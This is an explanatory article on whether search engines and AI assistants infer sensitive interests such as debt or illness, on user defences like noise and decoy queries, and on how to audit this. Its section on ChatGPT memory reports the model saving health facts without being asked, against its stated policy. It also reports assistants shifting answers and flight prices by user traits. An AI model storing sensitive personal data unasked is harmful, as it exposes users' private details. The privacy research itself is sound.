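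A tester could narrow down the cause of a change in adverts by buying one, as XRay's developers did. For example, the tester could pay for a debt charity's advert to appear beside results for "help and advice", with no audience targeting, and see whether browsers with a debt-related history receive it more often. The tester would then know that this advertiser had learned nothing about those browsers, although changes in rival firms' bids could still affect how often the advert appeared.

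## Can noise, misleading clicks or proxy topics hide an interest?

A user who wants to hide an interest from a search engine can mix fake searches with her real ones, click on links that don't interest her, or search at length for a harmless proxy topic, such as a new car. When Mac Aonghusa and Leith tried all three on Google, random noise and misleading clicks had no consistent effect on the adverts Google showed. Proxy topics seemed to work perfectly, but they may have changed only the adverts and not what the engine had learned.

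The trials also test how the engine learns, because each defence changes only one kind of evidence. For instance, if a few unrelated searches made the insolvency adverts disappear, the engine would probably be relying on little more than the latest query.

### Defining plausible deniability

A denial is plausible if some other interest would explain the session about as well. For a sensitive topic $c$, the 2017 paper compares the two explanations as a ratio:

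$$D_k(c) = \frac{\Pr(\text{session up to step } k \mid \text{interest in } c)}{\Pr(\text{session up to step } k \mid \text{some other interest})}$$

The user has plausible deniability at level ε if this ratio lies between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. If ε is 0.1, an interest in debt could explain the woman's searches at most about 1.1 times as well as her other possible interests do.

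The full definition has a second parameter, $m$, which is the number of topics that must fit the session about equally well. The experiments use $m = 2$, where the alternative to the sensitive topic is "anything else". Mac Aonghusa and Leith want at least one of the topics to be harmless, but their formula doesn't require it. A session that fitted bankruptcy and gambling addiction equally well would satisfy it, even though both topics are sensitive.

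### From PRI+ scores to PDE

An outsider can't calculate these probabilities, but PRI+ scores offer a way to estimate the ratio. Each score estimates how far a page has raised or lowered the probability of a topic. Dividing the score for the topic by the score for everything else gives

$$\frac{M_k(c)}{M_k(\bar c)} = \frac{\Pr(c \mid \text{page}) \,/\, \Pr(\bar c \mid \text{page})}{\Pr(c) \,/\, \Pr(\bar c)}$$

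where $\bar c$ means any interest other than $c$. The right-hand side is the odds after seeing the page divided by the odds before, which is a likelihood ratio.

Some of this ratio may have nothing to do with the session, so every session opens with a probe before any other query. The estimator, PDE, divides by the ratio from that opening page and takes the absolute value of the natural logarithm:

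$$\text{PDE}_k = \left| \ln \left( \frac{\hat M_k(c)}{\hat M_k(\bar c)} \times \frac{\hat M_0(\bar c)}{\hat M_0(c)} \right) \right|$$

The prostate cancer advert in the earlier example scored 1.5 for prostate and 0.5 for other. Suppose the opening page had scored 1.2 and 0.8. The ratio of the two scores then doubles from 1.5 to 3, so PDE is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which Mac Aonghusa and Leith would report as 69%.

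### What a PDE of 47% means

The 2017 paper interprets a PDE of 47% as a difference in probability of *at least* 47% between an interest in the topic and an interest in anything else. This is a mistake. Take probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. Their log ratio is 0.69, but they differ by only 0.01. For any two probabilities $x > y$,

$$\ln\frac{x}{y} = \int_y^x \frac{dt}{t} \;\ge\; x - y$$

because $1/t$ is never below 1 when $t$ is at most 1. The log ratio therefore limits the difference from above, as a lemma in the paper's own appendix also proves. One of the values in the noise trials is 123%, and no two probabilities can differ by that much.

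PDE is better read as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A value of 0.47 then means the odds have changed by a factor of $e^{0.47}$, or about 1.6. The next table shows how much this matters if the adverts have moved towards the topic.

| PDE as printed | Odds multiplied by | Probability if it began at 2% | Probability if it began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 2.0% | 50.5% |
| 47% | 1.60 | 3.2% | 61.5% |
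| 68% | 1.97 | 3.9% | 66.4% |
| 123% | 3.42 | 6.5% | 77.4% |

Mac Aonghusa and Leith conclude that three to five revealing queries let an engine infer every topic they tested "on the balance of probabilities". On this reading, the adverts support that conclusion only if the chance that the user had the interest was already close to 50%. If a topic concerns one user in fifty, an observer who sees even the largest value they report would still be more than 90% sure that the user has no such interest.

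Another problem is that the absolute value removes the direction of the change, so adverts that point away from a topic can produce the same PDE as adverts that point towards it. This fits a definition that counts loss of interest as revealing, but a rise in PDE doesn't always mean that an interest has become harder to deny.

The earlier version of the paper, *It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search*, does calculate a difference in probability. It assumes that all twelve topics start equally likely and subtracts the probability of the least likely topic on a page from that of the most likely. The largest gap in a session averaged about 16 percentage points, and noise barely changed it.

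### Random noise

The trials reused most of the 2014 set-up, but the hourly scripts now ran in random order, so no topic had a fixed time of day. There were 21,861 probes, about 1,000 for each combination of noise and clicks. If these were spread evenly over the twelve topics, each combination had only about 14 sessions per topic, so modest differences between combinations may be due to chance.

Without noise or clicks, PDE scores seemed to depend on the wording of the queries. The median for disability was 9% for the first three probes, when the queries covered topics such as disabled parking. It rose to 40% at the fourth probe, after the queries moved on to named conditions such as spina bifida. Bankruptcy, with queries about lawyers and accountants, scored far higher than payday loans, with queries about social support. Mac Aonghusa and Leith suggest that people looking for expensive professional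 services are more valuable to a commercial search engine.

They then added one, two or three popular but irrelevant queries for every real one. A noise query always came immediately before the probe, so the latest query was never about the sensitive topic. The table shows the median PDE at the fifth probe, in per cent, for six of the eleven topics. The last four columns are from the click trials, which used no noise.

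| Topic | No noise or clicks | 1 noise query | 2 noise queries | 3 noise queries | Relevant clicks | Irrelevant clicks | Click everything | Two random clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anorexia | 52 | 45 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 6 | 57 | 11 |
| Bankruptcy | 48 | 45 | 38 | 49 | 38 | 36 | 46 | 35 |
| Divorce | 68 | 6 | 50 | 29 | 8 | 29 | 49 | 25 |
| Homosexuality | 19 | 70 | 64 | 59 | 80 | 27 | 71 | 42 |
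| Payday loans | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Prostate cancer | 17 | 16 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 42 | 17 | 44 |

The scores did not fall steadily as noise increased, as they should have if noise worked. For divorce, the score fell from 68% to 6% with one noise query per real query, but was 50% with two. A change in the adverts on offer, such as a law firm pausing its campaign, would explain this better than anything the engine learned from the noise. The scores for homosexuality rose at every noise level, and those for anorexia hardly changed.

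Adding noise queries did not make detection less accurate either. The classifier in *It wasn't me!* recognised the right topic on 96.1% of individual probe pages without noise and on 99.5% with three noise queries per real one.

This helps answer whether Google accumulated evidence over a session or only carried over the last query, which the 2014 trial left open. In the noisiest sessions, three unrelated queries separated every probe from the last sensitive query, and the adverts still matched the topic. An engine that carried over only the last query could not have produced that result.

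The failure of noise is consistent with the earlier worked example, in which unrelated queries barely offset the three about debt. Even with nine unrelated queries, the number the noisiest setting would add, the probability of a debt concern is still about 40%, far above the roughly 6% at which the insolvency firm won the advert auction.

### Misleading clicks

In the click trials, the program clicked only on relevant items, only on irrelevant ones, on everything, or on two items chosen at random.

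Clicking on irrelevant items had mixed results. PDE fell from 52% to 6% for anorexia and from 38% to 2% for diabetes, but rose from 17% to 42% for prostate cancer. The two versions of the paper also favour different strategies. The 2017 version, which uses PDE, rates irrelevant clicks as the best of a poor set. *It wasn't me!* reports detection rates instead, and by that measure irrelevant clicks made topics slightly easier to recognise. Only clicking on everything helped noticeably, cutting average detection per page from 96% to 91%, with the largest falls for London and unemployment. Since the two measures favour different defences in the same trials, the differences between defences are probably mostly noise.

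Mac Aonghusa and Leith conclude that the engine learns from clicks, but less consistently than from a revealing query. They suggest that a click on a relevant link refines the engine's estimate, while clicks on irrelevant links can't hide a topic that the query has already revealed. This is plausible because a user can only click on what the query brings up. However, the program again left each clicked page within seconds, which raises the same doubt as in the 2014 trial. The trials are therefore better evidence that hurried clicking hides an interest poorly than that clicks matter little.

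### Proxy topics

In the last defence, the user conducts a convincing session about another subject, the proxy topic, and adds queries about debt one at a time, rather than scattering random queries through a session about debt. Mac Aonghusa and Leith used three proxy topics likely to attract advertisers: event tickets, holidays and buying a car. They shuffled each sensitive query together with three or four queries on one proxy topic and put a probe before and after each block.

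They collected 2,300 of these sessions, covering every sensitive topic and click strategy. The maximum and median PDE were zero at all five probes for every topic. Because the estimator had readily detected learning in the other trials, they inferred that the proxy topics had misdirected Google.

The noisiest random-noise sessions, with three irrelevant queries for each sensitive one, diluted the sensitive queries almost as much as the proxy-topic sessions did, yet PDE for anorexia stayed at 48%. The same estimator, with the same training data, would have detected the familiar anorexia adverts in the proxy-topic sessions if they had still been there, so making the irrelevant queries coherent seems to have removed them.

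That doesn't show that Google failed to learn the sensitive topic. It could have detected both interests and given the ad space to a car dealer whose ad was worth more. A colleague looking at the screen would see nothing embarrassing, but the engine would still have the sensitive queries in its log and could use them later.

The estimator may also have been unable to recognise what was on the pages. Its training adverts came from the eleven sensitive topics and the "other" category, and none were labelled as cars, holidays or tickets. If the adverts on the opening page and a later page contain no words from the training adverts, the estimator treats both pages as no evidence, and PDE is exactly zero whatever the engine has learned.

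A row containing only zeros is still strange. Car adverts must sometimes contain ordinary words such as "free" or "online", which the estimator would probably know. The script for London included searches for hotels and cheap show tickets, so if Google had switched to adverts for holidays and concerts, the London score should have changed. The results heading mentions a band of three standard deviations, so the researchers may have set small values to zero, but the paper doesn't explain this.

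A better test would also train the estimator on adverts for the proxy topics. If Google had been misdirected, the probe pages should then show clear evidence of interest in cars or holidays. *It wasn't me!* had already said that a successful proxy would produce such evidence, but the 2017 paper reports no scores for the proxy topics. Until someone runs this test, the trial is good evidence that proxy topics can remove signs of a sensitive interest from a results page, but weak evidence that they hide the interest from the search engine.

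The defence also requires the user's software to send several extra queries for every real one, and if it works, it could fill her later results with unwanted content about cars. Mac Aonghusa and Leith expect search engines to adapt if many people use it.

### Separating real queries from fake ones

Random noise was used to hide interests long before these trials. TrackMeNot, a browser extension by Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum, sends fake queries at intervals so that the stored profile mixes real and false interests. According to *CYCLOSA* (2018), GooPIR joins each real query to several fake ones with the word OR. The engine gets a single request such as "bankruptcy OR tulips OR violin OR Peru", and the user's software picks out the relevant results. *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms* (2020) notes that sending the real and fake queries together removes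 timing clues.

The same paper warns that a sequence of disguised queries can still reveal the user's interest. Suppose GooPIR draws three fake topics at random from a list of 100 for each search. If the woman searches for debt three times, debt appears in all three requests. The chance that any of the first three fake topics also appears in both later requests is about $3 \times 0.03^2$, or 0.3%. Each request hides debt among three fake topics, but the search engine can pick it out by looking for the topic that all three requests share.

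Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena showed that TrackMeNot has a similar weakness. They trained ordinary classifiers on a user's recent search history to separate her real queries from the extension's fake ones. The 2011 paper *TrackMeNot* reports that these classifiers recognised the fake queries very reliably but also labelled about half of users' real queries as fake. The paper treats this as a serious flaw in the attack and adds that queries from later versions of the extension would be harder to filter out.

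If an engine's only purpose is to sell adverts, losing half of the real queries may not matter much. If each of the woman's three debt queries had an independent 50% chance of getting through the filter, at least one would get through 87.5% of the time. In the earlier auction example, one debt query was enough to bring up the insolvency firm.

SimAttack, a later method by Albin Petit and colleagues, compares each new query with what the attacker knows about the user's history. Mac Aonghusa and Leith report that it identified 45.3% of queries under TrackMeNot and 51.6% under GooPIR. Because the method relies on that history, a new worry should be easier to hide than an old one. A user's first query about debt, for example, is unlike their past queries and could pass for a fake.

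*TrackMeNot* also argues that fake queries can create some reasonable doubt. Once the extension is popular, any query in a log might be fake, even if the person it is attributed to doesn't use the extension. That doubt could help someone whose search log is used in court, but it does less against an advertising system that acts on weak guesses.

### Noise against a stored profile

The Google trials tested for an effect on adverts within a session. Firc, Klusáček and Malinka (2025), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tested noise against a long-term profile. They used the Czech search engine Seznam.cz because it shows users a list of the interests it has inferred about them, so they did not have to guess those interests from adverts.

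In one study, automated accounts made 30 searches a day on sport, technology and travel for ten days. One account also made 90 searches a day for random words in four languages. Its list of interests became very different from that of an account without this noise, but its search results changed only slightly. Making seven random queries for each real one distorted the list more than making one, and random queries in Czech alone worked better than queries in eight languages. Noise that began after five days still altered the existing profile.

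Noise may well distort a record built over days without diluting a session enough to change its adverts, which would explain the seemingly contradictory results on Google. The study also measured how much the lists differed, not whether the real interests had gone. If an engine lists three true interests and noise adds nine false ones, the Jaccard index between the two lists falls to 0.25, although all three true interests are still there. The noise would do little to help someone hide an illness that was one of those three.

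The statistics are also weaker than they look because each condition had only one account. Its daily readings aren't independent observations, just as 50 adverts in one browser aren't. Firc and colleagues also assume that the engine isn't designed to filter out fake queries. Their tool made none of the clicks a real searcher would make, which would be an obvious clue for an engine designed to filter them.

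### Sharing an identity

Another way to hide an interest is to search from an account that many people use. *3PS* (Mac Aonghusa and Leith, 2018) proposes a pool of shared accounts, each with its own mixture of interests. Each account publishes statistics about the words in its queries and results. The user's own software compares these statistics with her history and picks the closest account, so she can choose one without revealing her interests.

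Deniability now means that at most a fraction δ of the activity an observer sees concerns topics the user considers sensitive. The observer may know that someone using the account is in debt, but not know who it is.

The cost is relevance, because the engine now personalises for the group. The paper measures this "utility loss" by comparing the mixture of topics a user would get from her own account with the mixture she gets from the shared one:

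$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_c \left| p_{\text{own}}(c) - p_{\text{shared}}(c) \right|$$

Suppose 80% of the woman's searches would be about debt, but only 30% of the activity on the shared account is. The shares for debt and for all other topics each differ by 0.5, and the loss is half the sum of those differences, or 0.5. If 60% of the account's activity were about debt, the loss would fall to 0.2, but δ would double from 0.3 to 0.6. With only one sensitive topic, lowering δ to improve deniability increases the loss of relevance by the same amount.

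Mac Aonghusa and Leith tested the idea on a simulated search system filled with hotel reviews, product reviews and Google results. Simulated users picked the right account 98% of the time after three steps, and their average loss fell from 0.18 after three steps to 0.0002 after twenty. But each user searched only for their own topic, so the accounts they joined could become specialised in it. If only people in debt used an account, it would give them excellent results about debt, but they could not plausibly deny their interest in the topic.

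A separate experiment measured both the deniability gained from noise queries and the resulting loss. In the worst case, where every user had a specific interest, sending up to one noise query for each real one reduced the sensitive share of activity from 100% to 60% after twenty steps, with a loss of 20%. At 60%, an observer who guessed that a given search was sensitive would still be right more often than not. Greater variety among the users improved deniability but also increased the loss.

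The paper gives a real example of this drawback. A search for "cheap flights" through a gateway reserved for Irish users returned Irish websites and a flight-search box. The same search through a gateway shared by several countries returned British sites with prices in pounds.

The scheme also needs help from the search company, which would have to run the shared accounts and exempt them from its checks for robots. A company that earns money from individual profiles has little reason to agree. Users would still have to deal with cookies and network addresses, which could be used to tell them apart.

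### Rewriting queries, and using language models to recover them

A user can also avoid sending the real query. Her software might replace "how tumour grows" with "how cancer grows", "how infection spreads" and "how leukemia evolves", then pick useful pages from the combined results. *QuIPU* (De Faveri, Faggioli and Ferro) uses this example to show how little such rewriting may hide. *Web Privacy* (Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues, 2023) treats protecting a query's topic, which it calls coverage, as a separate requirement from making the query itself hard to identify.

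De Faveri and colleagues tested an attack that a search company could run with an ordinary language model. The model turns the rewritten queries into vectors and averages them, and the attacker ranks the queries in an old search log by how close they are to that average. The test log held 750,000 AOL queries plus the original queries, which favours the attacker because the right answer was always in the log. However, most common questions probably do appear in a large engine's log.

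The researchers scored each rewriting method from −1 to 1, where a positive score meant that the usefulness of the results exceeded the risk of a correct guess. Against an attacker who makes a single guess, a method that picks replacement words at random according to their similarity scored −0.26 on one set of test queries, while a method that adds noise to the words' vectors scored 0.34. Both methods had formal privacy guarantees and used the same range of ε values, so the stated ε did not reliably indicate how well a query was hidden.

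Asking a language model to check the disguise may not solve this. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Traditional Privacy Measures* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that the privacy scores language models gave to rewritten queries tracked simple measures of how similar the rewrites were to the originals. Those measures don't estimate how easily an attacker could guess the original query.

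*PromptPET* (2026) applies the older idea behind GooPIR to chatbots. If a question mentions a therapist, the software asks the chatbot to answer it twice, once with "therapist" and once with a decoy such as "dentist", under separate headings. It then deletes the decoy's answer before the user sees it. A single question leaves the chatbot with two candidates for the real topic. If "therapist" keeps appearing across questions while the decoys change, the chatbot can infer that it is the real one, just as a search engine can with GooPIR.

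## How do AI assistants learn sensitive interests, and can the same tests detect it?

The woman with the debts typed "clear your debts" into a search engine. She might write to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, "I'm two payments behind on the mortgage, my husband doesn't know, and I get paid on the 28th. What should I do first?" She has described her debt problem, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it from odds and click rates. She has also disclosed that her husband doesn't know, which the search query would not have revealed.

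An assistant can use this message in much the same ways as a search engine. It can respond to the message alone, or the message can influence the rest of the conversation, because the software normally gives the model the earlier messages before each reply. Many assistants also have a memory that carries facts into later conversations. A search engine might store her debts as numbers in a vector, but an assistant's memory can be a plain sentence that anyone who opens her account could read, such as "Is behind on the mortgage and has not told her husband".

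An AI assistant can personalise its answers as well as its adverts. A search engine that personalises its results chooses among existing pages, whereas an assistant can write something different for each user. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that tests on an assistant without memory can therefore miss effects that real users experience.

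### What ChatGPT stores

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 users who had used their right under the GDPR to obtain their records and had donated them for research. Each user had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, so they probably had more memories than a casual user.

In the version of ChatGPT the researchers studied, the model could call a separate tool during a conversation to save a short text about the user. The records include each use of the tool, so the researchers could match every memory to the message that prompted it. Only 84 memories, or 4%, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT started the other 96% itself. A search for set phrases will miss some requests, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion that ChatGPT started most of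 the memories.

About 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT, so the system mainly recorded disclosures and only sometimes guessed. About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure when making career decisions.

Dash and colleagues report that OpenAI's policy was for ChatGPT not to store information about a user's health, race or religion unless the user explicitly asked. To check this, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, label each memory using the GDPR's definitions. It labeled 28% of memories as containing personal data and 7% as containing specially protected data, most often about health. Health facts appeared in the memories of 35% of participants.

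Explicit requests can't account for all of this. Seven per cent of 2,050 is about 144 memories, so even if each of the 84 requests had been for one of these, about 60 would remain that nobody had asked ChatGPT to save.

The labels are less certain. Two of the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but they agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. This disagreement matters for a category that covers 7% of the data, because mislabelling a small part of the other 93% could change the category's total a lot.

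The figure for participants is more fragile still, because a single wrong label is enough to count someone as having a stored health fact. Only 65 of the 80 participants had any memories, with an average of about 32 each. If GPT-4o had wrongly labelled just 1% of harmless memories as being about health, the probability of at least one false health fact among 32 memories would be

$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 0.275$$

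But an error rate that low would produce only about 20 false health memories, and the study's percentages imply nearly 90 in total. So it is fairly safe to conclude that ChatGPT stored health facts without being asked, but the share of users affected could be well below 35%. The percentages for participants also seem to leave out the 15 people with no memories. The reported 91% of participants with personal data stored would be 73 of the 80, but only 65 had any memories at all. If so, 35% means about 23 people.

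ChatGPT's memory has since changed and now synthesises a user's previous conversations, including details the user never asked it to remember, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), published by a technology policy centre at Princeton University. Counts of separate entries from the older tool may not describe the newer system well.

Dash and colleagues also propose a defence that warns users when a message may create a sensitive memory and suggests another wording. In their tests, more than 94% of the reworded messages prevented the sensitive fact from being attributed to the user. To predict what ChatGPT would save, they trained open models to imitate its memory, but the models' entries were only about 60% similar to the real ones, so the defence could be less effective on ChatGPT itself.

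An assistant that runs in a browser can also learn from the pages its user reads. Vekaria and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, audited ten popular AI assistants that run as browser extensions. They recorded the extensions' network traffic while browsing as an invented user, then sent prompts to test whether the assistants had profiled that user. The extensions often sent the full content of a page to their companies' servers, even when it contained health information. Several inferred traits such as age, gender, income and interests, and carried this profile from one browsing context to another, so they must have been using more than the page on the screen.

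### When the answer changes

The CITP Blog post reports a test of whether memory changes ChatGPT's answers about politics. Political opinions are among the GDPR's specially protected data. In the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the study recruited 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's own ChatGPT account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

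Repeating each setting gives the researchers a measure of noise, much as duplicate accounts did in the audits of Google. ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so a difference between one answer with memory and one without it means little. The useful quantity is

$$\text{effect of memory} = \overline{d}(\text{on}, \text{off}) - \overline{d}(\text{off}, \text{off})$$

where $\overline{d}$ is the average difference in political slant between two answers to the same question. Two AI models from different companies scored the slant on a seven-point scale, without knowing which answers had used memory.

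An answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points on the scale) more than two answers without memory did. With memory on, answers also moved slightly towards the user's own party. Participants had told the researchers their party, but the researchers had not passed this on to ChatGPT, so the shift must have come from something in the participants' accounts. That could have been a stored statement about politics, or a detail such as a job or hobby that hints at someone's views.

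The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, and the sources and tone hardly changed. The answers seemed to differ mainly in what they emphasised. A user looking at one answer would be unlikely to notice this, and a test that searched only for the name of a party would probably miss it. Turning memory off doesn't make ChatGPT treat everyone alike, because the model often still has access to the user's name and approximate location.

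Effects can be much larger when an assistant has explicit facts about a user. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, who gave 13 models invented profiles that included financial details. Over 325,000 runs, they tested how the models' recommendations varied with wealth. The flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy users cost an average of $198 more than those it recommended to poor users. These experiments measured how models use information about income but didn't test whether they can infer it, since the researchers supplied it.

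### How ChatGPT chooses adverts

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 for some US users of the Free plan and the cheap Go plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explains that if several advertisers are eligible, the user first sees the advert most relevant to the chat. Advertisers get only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and can't access chats or memories. Free users can opt out of adverts.

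According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI's documentation describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Advertisers provide context hints describing the kinds of conversation their advert would suit, and the system combines relevance with the bid. In the simplest version, each advert's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, which replaces the predicted click rate used in the earlier search auction. The winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score.

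Suppose the insolvency firm again bids £8 and has a relevance of 0.2 to "I need some help and advice", while the advice app bids £2 and has a relevance of 0.9. The app wins by 1.8 to 1.6. If the woman's earlier messages about her mortgage raise the firm's relevance to 0.5, its score rises to 4.0 and it wins, paying 1.8/0.5, or £3.60. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real formula is probably more complicated, but the example shows how earlier messages could change which advert appears without the advertiser seeing those messages.

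Published accounts differ on how much of a user's history ChatGPT uses to choose adverts. In the spring of 2026, Search Engine Land reported that it used both the topic of the conversation and memory. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version that uses the current question, the user's rough location and the type of device. That version doesn't yet use earlier chats, and users get a choice before their adverts are personalised. The two reports may describe different countries or different stages of the launch. A tester needs to record the date, the country and the account's settings, because a result from one version may not apply to another.

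Advertisers can also target ChatGPT users they already know by email address, phone number or a phone's advertising identifier, according to *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media. 404 Media ran two campaigns to see how the system worked. Cox placed his advert without using anyone's personal data (*ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, Cox, 2026), so his test shows which options the system offers but not how well they reach a particular person.

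Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) describes how an advertiser uploads a list and OpenAI checks it against its users. OpenAI told 404 Media that a list needs at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can aim an advert at it, and that being on a list is not enough by itself to make an advert appear. Advertisers can use lists with fewer matches only to exclude people. OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded files within 24 hours. According to Dellinger's *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads* (2026), it also doesn't reveal which people it matched.

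These lists can explain an alarming advert even if ChatGPT has learned nothing about the woman. If she sees an advert for debt consolidation in ChatGPT, a lender may have uploaded a list of customers that includes her.

Visits to other websites are another possible cause. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, recorded traffic from a phone and found that ChatGPT creates an identifier linked to the user's account. When the user later visits a website with OpenAI's advertising code, the browser sends OpenAI that identifier and information about the page. Buchodi saw this code on more than 1,000 web addresses. OpenAI can thus connect a visit to a loan company's site with a ChatGPT account, although the traffic doesn't show whether OpenAI uses the visit to choose adverts. This tracking resembles the remarketing in the Canadian sleep-apnoea case,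 and a test account should avoid advertisers' websites for the same reason.

### Health, money and who sees the adverts

OpenAI said that during the test, adverts could not appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics, or in the accounts of users it knew or predicted to be under 18. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported that by August 2026 the company was allowing some health and finance adverts. It had changed its rules four times since March. It still bans certain medical claims and health adverts that exploit people's distress, according to Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*. In Evertune's sample, questions about pharmaceutical products produced less than half as many adverts as questions about cars, hotels or banking.

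SoFi, a US lender, was the biggest advertiser in Evertune's sample, with 7.1% of all adverts. Many people without debts must therefore see loan adverts in ChatGPT, so such an advert is weak evidence about any one user.

It is also unclear whether a rule about adverts "near" a topic covers what the system remembers from earlier conversations. If the woman discusses depression on Monday and asks for holiday ideas on Tuesday, the second conversation isn't obviously near the first. The system could also withhold adverts on Tuesday because it remembers the depression. A tester should therefore count the adverts as well as read them, since missing adverts could be a sign of learning.

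The largest academic study of these adverts so far concerns income. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses who sees adverts on the cheaper plans. The underlying study, by the same three researchers and Ro Encarnación, used 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

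Accounts representing poorer people were more likely to get adverts. The odds of seeing one fell by a factor of 0.98 for every extra $1,000 of median household income. The effect sounds slight, but it compounds. If it holds across the range, an account with an income $50,000 higher has odds of only

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

times as great. The study found no significant relationship with race, though its sample was too small to settle that question.

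The study doesn't show that ChatGPT inferred anyone's income from their conversations. The researchers based the accounts on the characteristics of neighbourhoods, and ChatGPT can use a rough location to choose adverts. Advertisers may have wanted customers in those places, or the simulated users may have asked different questions. A new study could separate these explanations by keeping the location and questions the same and varying only what each simulated user had said about money in earlier conversations.

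### Google's AI Mode

Google has more personal data than OpenAI because many of its users also rely on it for email, photos and maps. In January 2026, Google began letting some US subscribers opt in to connecting Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. AI Mode could then use a hotel booking in a user's inbox to answer a question about a trip. An inbox may also contain a letter from a bank or a reminder from a clinic, so connecting it can give AI Mode access to facts that the user never typed into a search box.

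AI Mode and ChatGPT both show adverts for 25% to 30% of commercial queries, according to Kitson (2026) in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, based on 50,000 prompts tested by the marketing software company SE Ranking. Southern (2026), in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, reported that the adverts cluster in apparel and electronics. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* reports that Google uses its existing advert auctions and signals for AI Overviews. A search engine that acted on weak guesses about debt in those auctions could presumably do the same when placing adverts beside an AI-written answer.

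Google's promise not to base adverts on sensitive facts doesn't cover AI Mode's answers. If AI Mode mentions cheap ways to travel because it has read an email about missed payments, someone looking over the user's shoulder might guess about the missed payments. A tester could use XRay's method of placing different emails in different accounts, then check whether AI Mode's answers to an ambiguous question depend on those emails.

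### Adapting the probe test

The probe query also works in an assistant, with a few changes. "Help and advice" could become "I need some help and advice. Where should I start?" To test memory, the tester has to send it in a new conversation, because in the old one the model still receives the earlier messages about debt, and the test would detect only that context.

A tester could adapt the two-week trial proposed earlier by discussing debt in a randomly chosen half of a set of new accounts and gardening in the rest. The tester would then open a new conversation in each account and send the probe, with memory switched on in a random half of each group. The following results are invented.

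| Earlier conversations | Answers that mention money trouble, memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 34% | 14% |
| Gardening | 12% | 12% |

Discussing debt raises the rate by 22 percentage points with memory on and by 2 points with memory off. Memory therefore accounts for 20 points, and the other 2 come from chance or from something else the company keeps about the account. A permutation test would show how likely chance alone would be to produce a 20-point difference.

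Because answers vary so much, one probe in each of a few accounts isn't enough. The tester can send more probes from each account or use more accounts, and these don't help equally. If $n$ accounts each send $m$ probes, the variance of a group's average is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nm}$$

Here $\sigma_a$ measures how much accounts differ from each other, and $\sigma_r$ measures how much repeated answers within one account differ. Extra probes reduce only the second term. Suppose 20% of answers mention money trouble on average, and the rates for individual accounts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table shows the typical chance error (the standard error) when comparing two groups.

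| Accounts per group | Probes per account | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 12.6 points |
| 20 | 10 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 100 | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 1 | 4.0 points |

Sending ten probes from each account is much better than sending one, but sending 100 is only slightly better than sending ten. With a total of 200 probes per group, sending one from each of 200 accounts works better than sending ten from each of 20.

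As in the search trial, one probe per account is the safest design, because each probe becomes part of the account's history. Deleting the conversation may not remove what the system has already saved from it. This design takes a lot of work, since each account needs its own history.

Test accounts that hold real conversations create another problem. An assistant may ask a question, and accounts that answer differently will get different replies even if the assistant has learned nothing. Morosini and colleagues addressed this on X by having AI agents run the accounts. Each agent followed a fixed character description, and the researchers randomly varied one visible trait, such as age, between accounts with the same description. In a memory test, researchers would randomly vary the earlier conversations instead, and every account would follow the same instructions once the probe began.

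The answers will probably be more informative than the adverts. The simulated accounts in the income study received roughly one advert for every 35 conversations, so 200 probes would produce only about six. Commercial questions attract far more adverts, but a question such as "What is the best debt consolidation loan?" would be useless as a probe. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* also found that about one in seven adverts was no more closely related to its query than an advert paired with a random query.

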